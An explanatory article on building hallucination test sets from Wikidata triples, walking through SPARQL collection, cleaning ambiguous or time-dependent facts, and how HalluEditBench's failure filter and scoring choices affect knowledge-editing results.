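# Building hallucination test sets from Wikidata facts that a model already gets wrong

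## What is a Wikidata triple, and why test a model on facts it gets wrong?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer many factual questions from what they learned in training, and some of those answers are false. Researchers measure the problem with test sets, which are lists of questions with known answers. Some test sets come from Wikidata, a free database of general facts that volunteers edit. To build one, a researcher turns Wikidata facts into questions, asks one particular model all of them, and discards every question it answers correctly. That model should score zero on the remaining questions. Researchers use such sets mainly to test methods for correcting a model's false answers.

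### Items, statements and ranks

The Wikimedia Foundation, which also runs Wikipedia, launched Wikidata in October 2012. By October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. Most are items. An item stands for one thing, such as a city, a person, a film or a chemical element, and has an identifier that starts with Q. Properties stand for relations and have identifiers that start with P, such as P36 for "capital" and P22 for "father". A statement joins an item to a value through a property. A triple is just these three parts of the statement, called the subject, relation and object, as in (France, capital, Paris).

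New York City is item Q60, and Wikimedia's guide to the data format shows part of its record as it stood in February 2020. The item has labels in several languages ("New York City" in English) and aliases, or alternative names, such as "NYC" and "New York". A test should accept aliases, because a model that replies "NYC" has given the right answer. Under P6, "head of government", the record has two statements. One points to Michael Bloomberg and has two qualifiers, or notes attached to the statement, which give a start time of 1 January 2002 and an end time of 31 December 2013. The other points to Bill de Blasio, with a start time of 1 January 2014 and no end time.

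Each statement also has a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. De Blasio's is preferred. *Getting the Most out of Wikidata* (Malyshev, Krötzsch and colleagues, 2018) describes ranks as a simple filter for properties with many values. For example, a city may have population figures for a dozen different years, and editors mark the latest as preferred. They use "deprecated" for wrong statements that they keep on record, such as that Pluto is a planet.

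A bare triple includes none of this information. The triple (New York City, head of government, Michael Bloomberg) was true in 2010 but false in 2020, and only the qualifiers show when it was true. De Blasio left office at the end of 2021, so a test set that copied the preferred statement from that record would now have a false gold answer (the answer the test counts as correct).

### A query and what it returns

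Builders collect triples with SPARQL, a query language for databases of this kind. A simple query is a triple with a blank in it, and the database returns everything that fits the blank. Wikidata's *SPARQL tutorial* starts with the children of Johann Sebastian Bach, who is item Q1339:

```
SELECT ?person ?personLabel
WHERE {
  ?person wdt:P22 wd:Q1339 .
  SERVICE wikibase:label { bd:serviceParam wikibase:language "en" . }
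}
```

The third line is the triple: some person, father, Bach. The fourth adds a readable name to each identifier. The result is a table that begins like this:

| person | personLabel |
|---|---|
| wd:Q57225 | Johann Christoph Friedrich Bach |
| wd:Q76428 | Carl Philipp Emanuel Bach |

A builder gets one triple from each row, and the triple's direction affects how many right answers a question has. "Who was Carl Philipp Emanuel Bach's father?" has one right answer, while "Who was a child of Johann Sebastian Bach?" has many.

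The prefix "wdt:" in the query filters out some unwanted values because, as Malyshev and colleagues explain, it matches only the statements with the highest rank for that item and property. Wikidata's query manual gives the example of the United States, whose record lists New York, Philadelphia and Washington as capitals. A query with "wdt:" returns only Washington. But the prefix helps only where editors have ranked one value above the rest. On the tutorial page *Property paths*, a query for the publication dates of the nine films in the Star Wars series returns 32 rows, because each film opened on different dates in different countries.

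### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several different faults. Here it means a confident false answer to a closed-book factual question. An answer is confident if the model states it as fact, and a question is closed-book if the model gets only the question, with no search engine or supplied document. A reply of "I don't know" counts as an abstention, not a hallucination.

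This definition leaves out a fault that is common in summaries and translations, where the model contradicts the text it was given. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls that intrinsic hallucination. It also defines hallucination differently, as output that conflicts with either the supplied text or the model's training data, and treats conflict with real-world facts as a separate matter called factuality. If a model's training data ends before a change of mayor and the model names the old mayor, its answer is wrong but is not a hallucination under the *HalluLens* definition.

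The distinction matters because the two faults need different remedies. A Wikidata test cannot show which one occurred, because its builder has the reply and the gold answer but almost never the training data. It can measure the broader category that *KG-FPQ* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) calls factuality hallucination, which is text that departs from real-world fact for any reason.

Counting only confident wrong answers, rather than every question a model fails to answer correctly, makes a large difference to the numbers. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models short questions from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered about 9% correctly, declined to answer 83%, and gave a false answer to about 8%. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered about 17% correctly, declined 8%, and gave a false answer to about 75%. A builder who kept every question the Llama model didn't answer correctly would collect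 mostly questions it had declined to answer.

*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024) gives two reasons for closed-book testing, even though many chatbots can now search the web: people still often use models without any sources attached, and even when a model has sources, its stored knowledge can affect which answer it picks.

### Why the questions come from a knowledge graph

Wikidata is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. It appeals to test builders mainly because it saves labour. Someone who writes questions by hand must also find and check the answers, and *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* lists that labour among the chief faults of older test sets. In a triple, the object is already the answer, so test builders get it with almost no work, though a bad edit can make it wrong.

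Test builders can also use the graph to choose topics, so they know what each question is about before anyone reads it. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* presents HalluHunter, a system that takes a condition set by the user, such as "occupation: emperor", and turns it into a SPARQL query.

A graph also helps with contamination. Published test sets end up on the web, where developers get training text, so a model can score well because the questions were in its training data. With a graph, a builder can replace an old set with a newly generated one. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for every test by drawing random entities from the graph and requesting three facts about each. Some draws are harder than others, so it scales a model's accuracy by an estimate of the difficulty.

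Regenerating the questions gives only partial protection against memorisation. New questions stop a model from repeating answers from a memorised test, but the facts behind them are still in Wikidata and often in Wikipedia, which is very probably in every large model's training data. If the test set includes only questions the model gets wrong, each new batch must be run through the model again to find which ones to keep.

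Questions made from triples are older than today's chatbots. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues published LAMA, which used them to test what facts the language models of the time had stored. PopQA and Head-to-Tail, both from 2023, used such questions to compare how large language models did on well-known and obscure subjects. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced FACT-BENCH, which widened the range to 20,000 questions on 134 properties in 20 domains. GPT-4, the best of the 31 models tested, matched the gold answer on 65.9% of a hand-checked portion. All these sets had to keep the questions that models answered correctly, because they were built to measure how much a model had stored, and that can't be measured from failures alone.

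### What a set of failures is for

The clearest reason to remove the known facts comes from knowledge editing, which changes a trained model's answers about particular facts without retraining the whole model. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist of OpenAI and should be edited to name Jakub Pachocki. Researchers judge an editing method by counting the right answers after the edit, which overstates the method's effect if the model already gave many of those answers. On three commonly used data sets, Huang and colleagues found that Llama2-7B answered between 37% and 61% of the questions correctly before any edit, so a method that did nothing would have earned the same scores. Their own set, HalluEditBench, contains only questions the model got wrong, so the score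 before editing is 0%.

Failures also interest researchers who study why models err. Bang and colleagues name three possible sources of hallucination: the training data had little or nothing on the subject, the data was noisy or contradictory, or the model went wrong despite good data. Researchers can't tell from a wrong answer alone which of these happened. Sorting questions by whether the model has the fact can hold one source fixed. Zhu and colleagues did this by keeping the facts a model got right, rather than those it got wrong. They wanted to study errors caused by misleading questions, such as "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" (he died in New York City). They first asked each model the true version as a yes-or-no question three times and took the majority answer. To rule out plain ignorance, they asked the misleading version only if the model got the true one right. However,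 the right reply to the true version was always "yes", so a model that tends to agree with its user could pass this check without having the fact.

A set of failures is suited to studying cases where the model does not produce the fact. But a researcher who wants to know what distinguishes those failures also needs successes for comparison. Yuan and colleagues found that the popularity of a subject and the type of property predict right answers well, and that the domain predicts them less well. They could find this only because their set contained both right and wrong answers. A builder who may want to ask such questions later should also store the facts the model gets right, even though the test set leaves them out.

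HalluHunter uses a model's failures to find more failures. It starts with random triples. After each round, it draws some new triples from relations on which the model has done badly, and others whose subjects resemble those of failed questions, since a model that gets hydrogen's atomic mass wrong may well get oxygen's wrong too. A right answer can also lead to a random new triple. Across nine models, up to 55% of the questions led to errors. Because the search looks for questions the models are likely to get wrong, that figure is a poor estimate of how often they err on the questions people normally ask.

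### The pipeline in outline

Builders differ in the details, but a set of failures generally takes seven steps.

1. Query Wikidata for triples, topic by topic. The public query service cuts off any query after 60 seconds, and some builders, Yuan and colleagues among them, work from a downloaded copy of the database instead.
2. Clean the triples. Above all, drop those whose subject and relation occur with more than one object, as with Bach and his children.
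3. Word each remaining triple as a question, with a fixed template or with the help of a language model. All the questions together form the pool.
4. Ask the chosen model every question in the pool, closed-book.
5. Grade each reply against the gold answer, and accept aliases.
6. Keep the questions that the model answered wrongly. This is the failure filter, and the questions that pass it are the survivors. It retains every disagreement between the model and Wikidata, including those in which the model was right.
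7. Sample from the survivors, so that the final set is small enough to use and still covers all the topics.

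## How was HalluEditBench built, and what did its filter change?

Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench to test knowledge editing, and it follows this pipeline closely. It covers three small chat models, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, with about 2,000 questions for each. The questions differ between models because each model made different mistakes. Several editing methods scored far lower on these questions than on older data sets, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the older results may be unreliable. The failure filter probably explains little of the drop. A change in how researchers scored the replies is more likely the cause.

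### The scores that prompted it

Huang and colleagues first tested Llama2-7B on three older data sets, WikiData-recent, ZsRE and WikiBio. Before any edit, the model scored 47.40%, 37.49% and 61.35% on them. After edits with a method called FT-L, it scored 56.30%, 53.82% and 66.70%. FT-L had added between 5 and 16 points, but someone who saw only the later scores would think it had corrected more than half of the facts.

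### From 143,557 triples to 2,000 questions per model

On 8 September 2024, Huang and colleagues collected 143,557 triples through Wikidata's public query service, so the gold answers are at best correct as of that date. The triples covered 26 topics, such as country and brand, with at least 100 triples in each. The topics belonged to nine domains: art, business, entertainment, event, geography, health, human, places and technology.

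They then dropped every triple whose subject and relation also occurred with a different object. For example, Canada has diplomatic relations with both India and Greece, so they dropped both triples.

Fixed rules turned the remaining triples into questions. The triple (Trinidad and Tobago, highest point, El Cerro del Aripo) became "What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago?", and (Fiat, founded by, Giovanni Agnelli) became "Who was Fiat founded by?" The second question is clumsy because the rule kept the relation's wording.

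The models answered at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next piece of text, so a second run should give the same reply. Llama3-8B named Pierrepont Hill as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago and "Vincenzo" as the founder of Fiat, so the filter kept both questions. Huang and colleagues collected 12,619 wrong answers from Llama2-7B, 13,210 from Llama3-8B and 14,366 from Mistral-v0.3-7B. They kept a sample of roughly one in six or seven of these that covered every topic.

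### What the counts leave open

Huang and colleagues don't report how many questions they asked, and the paper gives no way to work it out, so those three counts can't be converted into error rates. The figure of 143,557 can't be used as the total because it includes triples they later dropped. Dividing 12,619 by it would give Llama2-7B an error rate of 8.8%, or about 91% right answers, which isn't credible for a small model from 2023 given that GPT-4 scored only 65.9% on the hand-checked part of FACT-BENCH. They must have asked far fewer than 143,557 questions.

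The order of the three models is also odd. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, applied a failure filter to QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions that they took from three ordinary question-answering data sets, and they reported both numbers:

| Model | Questions failed | Share of 19,249 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 12,715 | 66% |
| Llama-3-8b | 10,467 | 54% |
| Mistral-7b | 10,213 | 53% |

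Llama 2 failed most often there, yet it has the fewest wrong answers in HalluEditBench. Both results can be right, because the questions differ and the model versions may too. The gap could also come from grading. If Llama2-7B often declined to answer, and Huang and colleagues didn't count abstentions as hallucinations, its total would be low regardless of how much it knew.

The paper doesn't include an answer-matching rule, which would help to settle this. Huang and colleagues write only that they compared the replies with the gold answers, so it is unclear whether they would have counted "Agnelli" as right for "Giovanni Agnelli", whether they accepted aliases, or how they treated "I don't know".

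The number of questions per topic appears only in a chart. Huang and colleagues inspected the later, machine-written questions by hand, but they don't report checking whether the Wikidata answers were true. They have put their code, results and data on the project's website, which is the first place to look for the matching rule and the topic counts before reusing the set.

### Five ways to judge an edit

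After an edit corrects a model's answer to one question, the model may still give the old answer when the wording changes, or the edit may damage other facts. To test for these problems, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, write more questions for each fact left after filtering. They gave it the triple, the original question and the model's wrong answer, and it wrote a paraphrase, two yes-or-no questions, a multiple-choice question, a reversed question and a question about something else related to the same subject. A second prompt asked for a chain of questions, each building on the one before.

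The five measures are:

- **Efficacy:** the share of the original questions that the edited model answers correctly.
- **Generalization:** the share it answers correctly when asked for the same fact in other forms, such as "Which company was founded by Giovanni Agnelli?"
- **Portability:** the share it answers correctly when the question requires the new fact plus up to five further steps, such as the nationality of Fiat's founder.
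- **Locality:** the share of questions about other facts on the same subject to which the model's answer stays the same after the edit.
- **Robustness:** how often the model stands by the new answer when the user calls it wrong, over as many as ten rounds.

Efficacy is the simplest of these and the only one that must start at zero. The others depend on text GPT-4o wrote, some of which is unreliable. The first prompt gave GPT-4o the object of the triple as the correct answer, so this step was unlikely to catch label errors. For the chains, GPT-4o had to supply new gold answers, and the worked example in its instructions contains an outdated one, naming MacKenzie Scott as the spouse of Amazon's founder although she and Jeff Bezos divorced in 2019.

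The chain about Fiat has a different problem, a question with more than one correct answer. Its fourth question asks which famous ancient structure stands in the capital of the founder's country. The gold answer is the Colosseum, but the Pantheon would be just as good. Huang and colleagues had removed triples with several objects to avoid this kind of question, but such questions reappear in the chains.

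A model can also answer some later questions in a chain correctly without using the edited fact. The answer to the third Fiat question is the capital of the founder's country, and a model can guess Rome just from Fiat being Italian. Huang and colleagues found that unedited models answered some of the longer questions correctly despite failing the first step, and they suggest that the models may have memorised those answers. Shortcuts like the one to Rome seem at least as likely. In either case, a right answer far down the chain is weak evidence that the model reasoned from the new fact.

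A model that said yes to everything would get a perfect robustness score, because the right reply to the follow-up question is always "Yes". The model is told that its answer was wrong and then asked, for instance, whether El Cerro del Aripo is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago.

### How the seven methods ranked

Huang and colleagues tested seven editing methods. Three of them fine-tune the model, training it further on the corrected fact. FT-L and FT-M both retrain a single layer. FT-L limits how much the weights (the model's internal numbers) can change. According to the notes for the editing toolkit EasyEdit, FT-M trains on the target answer and masks the original text. The third method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

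ROME and MEMIT first locate the part of the model that seems to hold the fact. ROME then makes a small change to one layer, and MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers so it can insert thousands of facts at once. ICE and GRACE leave the original weights unchanged. ICE puts the new fact into the prompt. GRACE attaches a store of corrections to one layer and turns it on or off for each input.

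The efficacy ranking was broadly the same for all three models. The locality ranking was not, as the table shows (1 is best):

| Method | Efficacy, all models | Locality, Llama2-7B | Locality, Mistral-v0.3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| ICE | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| LoRA | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| ROME | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MEMIT | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| FT-M | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| FT-L | 7 | 4 | 7 |

GRACE scored highest on efficacy, but it made the models worse on every kind of reworded question, some of which they had answered correctly before editing. ICE was the only method that clearly improved generalization, and it slightly improved portability, which the other methods mostly harmed. However, models edited with ICE or GRACE tended to change their answers when the user kept objecting. ROME and MEMIT held up well against repeated objections on Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, but every method did very poorly on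 Llama2-7B.

The results also varied by domain. With ICE on Llama3-8B, nearly 80% of answers to the locality questions stayed the same in the places domain, compared with about 50% in art.

The locality scores are very low. On Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, every method except FT-M and ICE scored below 40%. Yang and colleagues tested some of the same methods one edit at a time and found consistently good locality, but their test was much easier. After an edit about whom the photographer Grete Stern married, they asked when the clock tower in London was built. Huang and colleagues asked about the subject of the edit itself, where damage is more likely.

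Changes in wording may also have lowered these scores. One locality question asks what type of vehicles Fiat is known for, and a model could reply "cars" before the edit and "small cars" after it. A strict text comparison would count this harmless rewording as damage. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes a similar problem with fixed gold answers, where "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" are the same answer but don't match as text. HalluEditBench avoids some of this problem by comparing the model's replies before and after the edit.

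### Did the filter cause the drop?

FT-M had scored between 99.98% and 100% on the three older data sets, but on HalluEditBench its efficacy was only about 60% for Llama2-7B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. MEMIT, which had scored between 94.68% and 97.10%, dropped in a similar way. The filter can't explain FT-M's drop, even though removing the questions a model already gets right should make a test harder. FT-M had failed so few questions on the older data sets that filtering them this way would still have left it with a nearly perfect score.

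Let p be the share of questions that the model answers correctly before editing, and A the share it answers correctly afterwards. Some of A comes from old right answers that survive the edit, a fraction r of them. The rest comes from failures that the edit corrects, a fraction e of those. Then

A = p × r + (1 − p) × e

The failure filter keeps only the second group, so e is the score that the method would get on a filtered version of the same data set. It is smallest when the edits spoil none of the old right answers (r = 1), which gives

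e ≥ (A − p) / (1 − p)

On ZsRE, p was 37.49%, and the results for three of the methods are:

| Method | Score on all of ZsRE | Lowest possible score on the failures alone |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 99.98% | 99.97% |
| MEMIT | 95.86% | 93% |
| FT-L | 53.82% | 26% |

The filter could halve FT-L's score, so it does expose a weak method that was getting credit for facts the model already knew. It can't lower FT-M's score, because a method that gets every fact right also gets right the ones the model originally missed. FT-M's lower score on HalluEditBench than on ZsRE must therefore come from another change, either in the questions or in the scoring.

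Yang and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two. They say that editing research usually scores models with teacher forcing. Instead of letting the model write its own answer, the tester supplies the correct answer so far at each step and checks whether the model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola", Stern's husband. A model that would have named someone else is still given "Horacio" and only has to continue with "Coppola". The tester also gives partial credit for each matching token and stops at the length of the correct answer, so anything the model would have added after that doesn't count against it.

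For comparison, they let the edited models write freely until they stopped, after a prompt with instructions, and had another language model judge the replies. These are some of their results for Llama-2-7b-chat. The ZsRE questions are unfiltered, and the QAEdit questions are only those that the model had failed:

| Method | ZsRE, usual scoring | ZsRE, free answers | QAEdit failures, usual scoring | QAEdit failures, free answers |
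|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 56.2% | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 96.4% | 74.1% | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 95.0% | 68.5% | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| GRACE | 98.6% | 3.3% | 98.3% | 1.2% |

FT-M still scores 100% with the filter and the usual scoring, but 56.2% without the filter and with free answers. Changing the scoring alone is enough to produce a drop as large as the one in HalluEditBench. The 61.1% on QAEdit's failures is also close to the roughly 60% that Huang and colleagues found for the same model.

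Huang and colleagues don't report how they matched answers, so this isn't proof. But they took the evaluation setting for the older data sets from a survey by the team behind EasyEdit, and that setting probably used teacher forcing. If it did, the scores before editing were inflated too. The 37.49% score on ZsRE would then include partial credit for wrong answers, and Llama2-7B would have known a smaller share of the facts. Filtering would still be justified, but the problem it solves would be smaller than it looked.

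GRACE's results are the hardest to reconcile, because it has the best efficacy of the seven methods in HalluEditBench but almost the worst possible score in the free answers that Yang and colleagues collected. They attribute this failure mainly to the edited model adding false information after the right answer. A matching rule that accepted any reply containing the gold answer would count such replies as correct. Adding instructions before the question also cut GRACE's score on Llama-3-8b from 99.8% to 41.2%, with the rest of the usual scoring unchanged, while FT-M's fell only from 100% to 93.7%. HalluEditBench measures efficacy with the exact question that the model had failed, which may favor a method that looks up stored corrections. Until HalluEditBench's matching rule is known, GRACE's first place is best read as a result about those exact questions.

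Newer work on editing has partly moved to stricter scoring. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) measures locality with both teacher forcing and freely generated answers. *ALOE* (2026) requires an exact match with the answer, though it still uses ZsRE as one of its three test sets. Its editing method, also called ALOE, had an efficacy between 95.5% and 99.9% on the three sets, so a failure filter would probably change those scores little. On rephrased questions, the method scored between 21.7% and 47.2%.

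## How does a triple become a question with one right answer?

If a question has two right answers and Wikidata holds only one of them, a model that gives the other will seem to have failed, and the failure filter will keep the question. Builders therefore have to clean the triples before they ask the model anything.

### Counting the recorded objects

The usual first step is to drop every pair of subject and relation that occurs with more than one object. This step removed (Canada, diplomatic relation, India) from HalluEditBench. HalluHunter applies the same rule to questions that ask for a name. In the examples from *Identifying the Achilles' Heel*, it keeps (China, capital, Beijing) and rejects (China, city, Shanghai). *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) also uses the rule for WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 questions from changes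 to Wikidata between February and July 2024.

The count of correct answers has to cover the whole database. A builder who samples triples first may draw the one linking Canada to India, miss Canada's other partners, and conclude that India is the only answer. Counting with the "wdt:" prefix carries a similar risk, because it omits lower-ranked values that may also be true.

Even a full count discards good questions. New York City has had many mayors, so the rule drops the question of who is mayor now. Wikidata can also hold conflicting values for the same fact, as *Introducing MathQA* (2019) explains, so the rule drops a museum with two recorded founding years, although only one can be right. Li (2026) kept some of these conflicting cases in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which estimates the size of models from their answers to 1,400 questions about obscure facts, 557 of them from Wikidata.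 Where Wikidata had conflicting dates, Li used the one with the most references and dropped the question only if that didn't settle the conflict.

The bad questions that the rule keeps are a bigger problem. Wikidata is incomplete, so the only recorded object may be one of several correct answers. The triple (Fiat, founded by, Giovanni Agnelli) passed this check in HalluEditBench, but Agnelli founded Fiat in 1899 with a group of investors, including Emanuele Cacherano di Bricherasio. A model that named Cacherano would arguably be right, but the failure filter would count its answer as wrong and keep the question.

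Missing values probably do the most harm among obscure subjects. Robertson and colleagues warn that Wikidata under-represents non-English entities and marginalised topics. A subject with few editors is more likely to have one value where it should have three, and a model is also more likely to get such a subject wrong. Missing values are hard to count because nothing in the database marks them.

### Relations that allow only one answer

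A better test is whether the relation itself can have several true objects. Yuan and colleagues chose the relations in FACT-BENCH by hand for this reason, keeping "doctoral advisor" and rejecting "student of" because most people have had several teachers. This excludes every "student of" triple, even for someone who had only one teacher. The choice also takes judgement, since some people have two doctoral advisors. WikiBigEdit includes the question "Who was the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám?", about a Persian scholar who died in 1131, long before the modern doctorate existed.

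Wikidata's editors have already marked many properties with a single-value constraint, which means that an item should normally have only one value for that property. Such constraints highlight possibly conflicting or missing data, according to *Discovering Implicational Knowledge in Wikidata* (2019). They are only warnings, so editors can leave a second value in place. A builder who keeps only properties with this constraint doesn't have to pick relations by hand, and the selection reflects what editors believe about the world rather than how many values they have entered so far. This excludes relations such as "founded by", even for companies that had a single founder.

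Ranks and end dates apply to single statements, so a builder can use them to keep triples that the count would discard, for example by dropping New York's former mayors and keeping the present one. *AKEW* (2024) describes collecting the start time (P580) and end time (P582) of each triple, grouping the triples by subject and relation, and picking out the object that holds now, such as the current British prime minister. But editors often leave the dates out, so a statement without an end date may no longer hold. Thede and colleagues had date information for only 10,409 of their questions, about 2%. *PAT-Questions* (2024), a set that refreshes its answers by querying Wikidata, is similarly limited because P1365 ("replaces") is missing for some facts.

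Builders can also look for support outside Wikidata. Yuan and colleagues kept a triple only if its object appeared in the subject's Wikipedia article. This removes every subject without an article, including many obscure ones. The test is also loose, because an article can mention a town or a year for some other reason. After all this selection, they checked 2,000 questions by hand and found 201 that were ambiguous or unsupported by Wikipedia. A builder who only counts objects should expect more such questions.

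### Names that fit more than one thing

"In what year was Putnam founded?" has one right answer only if the reader knows which Putnam is meant. Li's query returned the town in Connecticut, but Florida also has a Putnam County. In an audit of the more obscure Wikidata questions, Li found that about 12% had this fault. The problem is worse for paintings, because dozens from the Renaissance are titled "Madonna and Child".

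Yuan and colleagues dealt with shared names by dropping every subject whose Wikipedia title contains brackets, as in "Mercury (planet)". This removes some very well-known subjects and keeps others whose names are ambiguous. Wikipedia uses a comma for American towns, so "Putnam, Connecticut" would pass, but a question made from the bare Wikidata label would identify the town only as "Putnam".

The alternative is to add a detail to the question. Robertson and colleagues add the lifespan for a person, as in "Robin Williams (1951–2014)", and the type of thing for everything else. Lifespans work well, but types often leave the name ambiguous. "The town of Putnam" rules out the county in Florida but not a second town of Putnam in New York State, and "the painting *Madonna and Child*" rules out almost none of the works with that title. They also instruct the model to write about the most relevant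 person or thing with the name, which helps only if the question is about that one.

Li chose a year, country, region, genre, language or publisher as the detail, depending on the subject, as in "the town of Eliot in York County, Maine" and "the 1522 painting 'The Virgin of Carmel'". The detail has to come from a different Wikidata field than the answer, because a lifespan, for instance, would give away a birth year. Li then ran an automatic check on the finished set, which flagged another 29 Wikidata questions where two or more items of the same type shared the subject's label and nothing in the question told them apart.

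These details also make questions easier. Li sorted questions into seven tiers by how large a model had to be to answer them, and adding a detail moved about 30% of the candidates for the hardest tier down two tiers. Someone building a set of questions that a model gets wrong must therefore add the detail before testing the model. If they add it afterwards, some of the questions in the set will be ones the model can answer once it knows which Putnam is meant.

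### Facts that change

Facts that change over time cause two problems. A fact may have changed after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, so the model had no chance to learn the new answer. Wikidata may also be out of date, so the model can be right even when its answer differs from the gold answer.

The first problem probably affects HalluEditBench, whose triples date from September 2024. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cutoff of Llama-2-7B-Chat at September 2022. If an office changed hands between those dates, the model's answer could be counted as a hallucination even though it was correct in 2022.

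To separate such cases, a builder needs the old values as well as the new one. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024), in *DyKnow*, fetch the current value from Wikidata at the time of the test, together with earlier values and the periods when they held. A reply can then be up to date, outdated or neither. Elbadry and colleagues go further and compare those periods with each model's cutoff. Suppose that a team had coach A until 2020, coach B from 2020 to 2023 and coach C from then on, and that the question asks who coaches it in 2026:

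| Reply | Model with a 2022 cutoff | Model with a 2024 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | Already outdated at the cutoff | Already outdated at the cutoff |
| B | Right at the cutoff, outdated since | Already outdated at the cutoff |
| C | Right | Right |
| D, who never coached the team | Matches no recorded coach | Matches no recorded coach |

This partly recovers *HalluLens*'s distinction between conflict with the training data and conflict with the world. A model with a 2022 cutoff that answers B needs an update, while a model that answers D may have made the name up. It may also have named a real coach whom Wikidata leaves out. Elbadry and colleagues warn that an incomplete timeline or an unrecognised alias can produce the same result.

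A model's confidence can't replace these dates. Working with six models, Elbadry and colleagues tried to detect which facts had changed since the cutoff. Methods based on uncertainty, consistency or signs of a correct answer scored between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity scored between 0.80 and 0.93, but training it required dated facts.

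Each question also names a year in which one person or organisation held the role from start to finish, so that it has only one right answer. This rule excludes every year with a handover and only works for relations with good dates. The main data set therefore has 1,342 facts on just four relations (head of government, head coach, chair and owner).

The second problem, a stale value in Wikidata, is harder to detect from the database alone. *Using Large Language Models for Knowledge Engineering (LLMKE)* (2023) gives the example of the carmaker Ferrari S.p.A. Models named Exor as its parent organisation, which matched Wikipedia and a 2021 company report. Wikidata had Ferrari N.V., which the paper calls outdated. But Ferrari N.V. is the listed company that owns Ferrari S.p.A., and Exor is Ferrari N.V.'s largest shareholder, so the problem may be that the relation allows two answers.

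A recent edit is weak evidence that a value is current. *EvoWiki* (2024) warns that even newly updated entries can contain old information, so it requires Wikidata and Wikipedia to agree. An editor may also add a fact today that has been true for centuries. *TemporalWiki* (2022) notes this problem in sets built by comparing two copies of Wikidata, and it applies to WikiBigEdit, where Omar Khayyám's advisor counts as an update. Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *WiDiff* that other edits correct mistakes or are vandalism. Their tool lets researchers query Wikidata's whole edit history, so someone building a test set could use it to see when a value appeared and what it replaced.

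At a minimum, a builder should store the query date, the exact model version and its cutoff, and any start and end dates for the fact. With these, a builder can set aside facts that changed after the cutoff, or keep them as a separate group for testing updates. Later users can rerun the query to find gold answers that have changed. Including facts that stayed the same also helps, as *ViAdminShift* (2026) does in a test on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. If a model does just as badly on the unchanged places, the reform doesn't explain its errors.

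Cutoffs aren't always available, though. Robertson and colleagues list none for five of their 25 models. A cutoff is also imprecise, because there was still little online about the last few months before it. A margin of several months on either side seems sensible.

### Templates and model-written questions

Even when a triple passes these checks, poor wording can still spoil the question. Fixed templates produce questions that are predictable and often clumsy, such as "Who was Fiat founded by?" A language model writes more natural questions but sometimes changes their meaning.

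*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* compares questions written by ChatGPT with questions generated by HalluHunter's rules. ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) wrote 200 questions from triples, and three annotators found that 26 of them, or 13%, didn't match their triples. Of the questions from HalluHunter's rules, 98.5% kept the intended meaning, although some had grammatical errors. The researchers hadn't tuned their prompts for ChatGPT, and the model dates from 2023, so a current one would probably make fewer mistakes.

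They then tried two ways to fix the grammar. An automatic grammar checker rejected about half of all the questions, many of them wrongly. Asking ChatGPT to rephrase the questions worked better and corrected all 48 that had errors, so HalluHunter now uses rules to set each question's meaning and a model to improve its wording. The annotators' report on the rephrasing step covers grammar and variety, so a builder who copies this step should check again that the questions still mean the same thing.

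Thede and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write their questions and then filtered the results automatically. Each question had to contain the subject and the relation without giving away the answer. Leaked answers matter less in a test set built from a model's failures, since the model will usually get those questions right and they will drop out. A missing or altered relation matters more, because the model may then give a correct answer that doesn't match the triple.

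Good wording also specifies how precise the answer should be. Everyone has one place of birth, but "Where was Dan Wickline born?" could be answered with "Norwalk" or "California". Yuan and colleagues therefore prompted their model to write "What city and state was Dan Wickline born in?"

### Three triples from start to finish

The following three triples come from HalluEditBench and Li's work. Each has a single recorded answer, so all three would pass the first check.

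| Check | (Trinidad and Tobago, highest point, El Cerro del Aripo) | (Eliot, inception, 1810) | (Roku, headquarters, Los Gatos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the relation have several true objects? | No | No, if the question specifies the event | Rarely |
| Does the name fit several things? | No | Yes: add "the town" and "in York County, Maine" | Possibly: add "the company" |
| Can the answer change? | Not in practice | No | Yes: add the date |
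| Is the wording exact? | Yes | "Founded" is unclear: use "incorporated" | Yes, if it asks for the city |
| Does a second source agree? | Yes | Yes | No: San Jose |
| Result | Keep | Keep with new wording | Drop |

The question about Eliot has to use "incorporated" instead of "founded" because settlers lived there in the 1600s, long before the town was incorporated in 1810. A model could reasonably answer "In what year was Eliot founded?" with a year in the 1600s.

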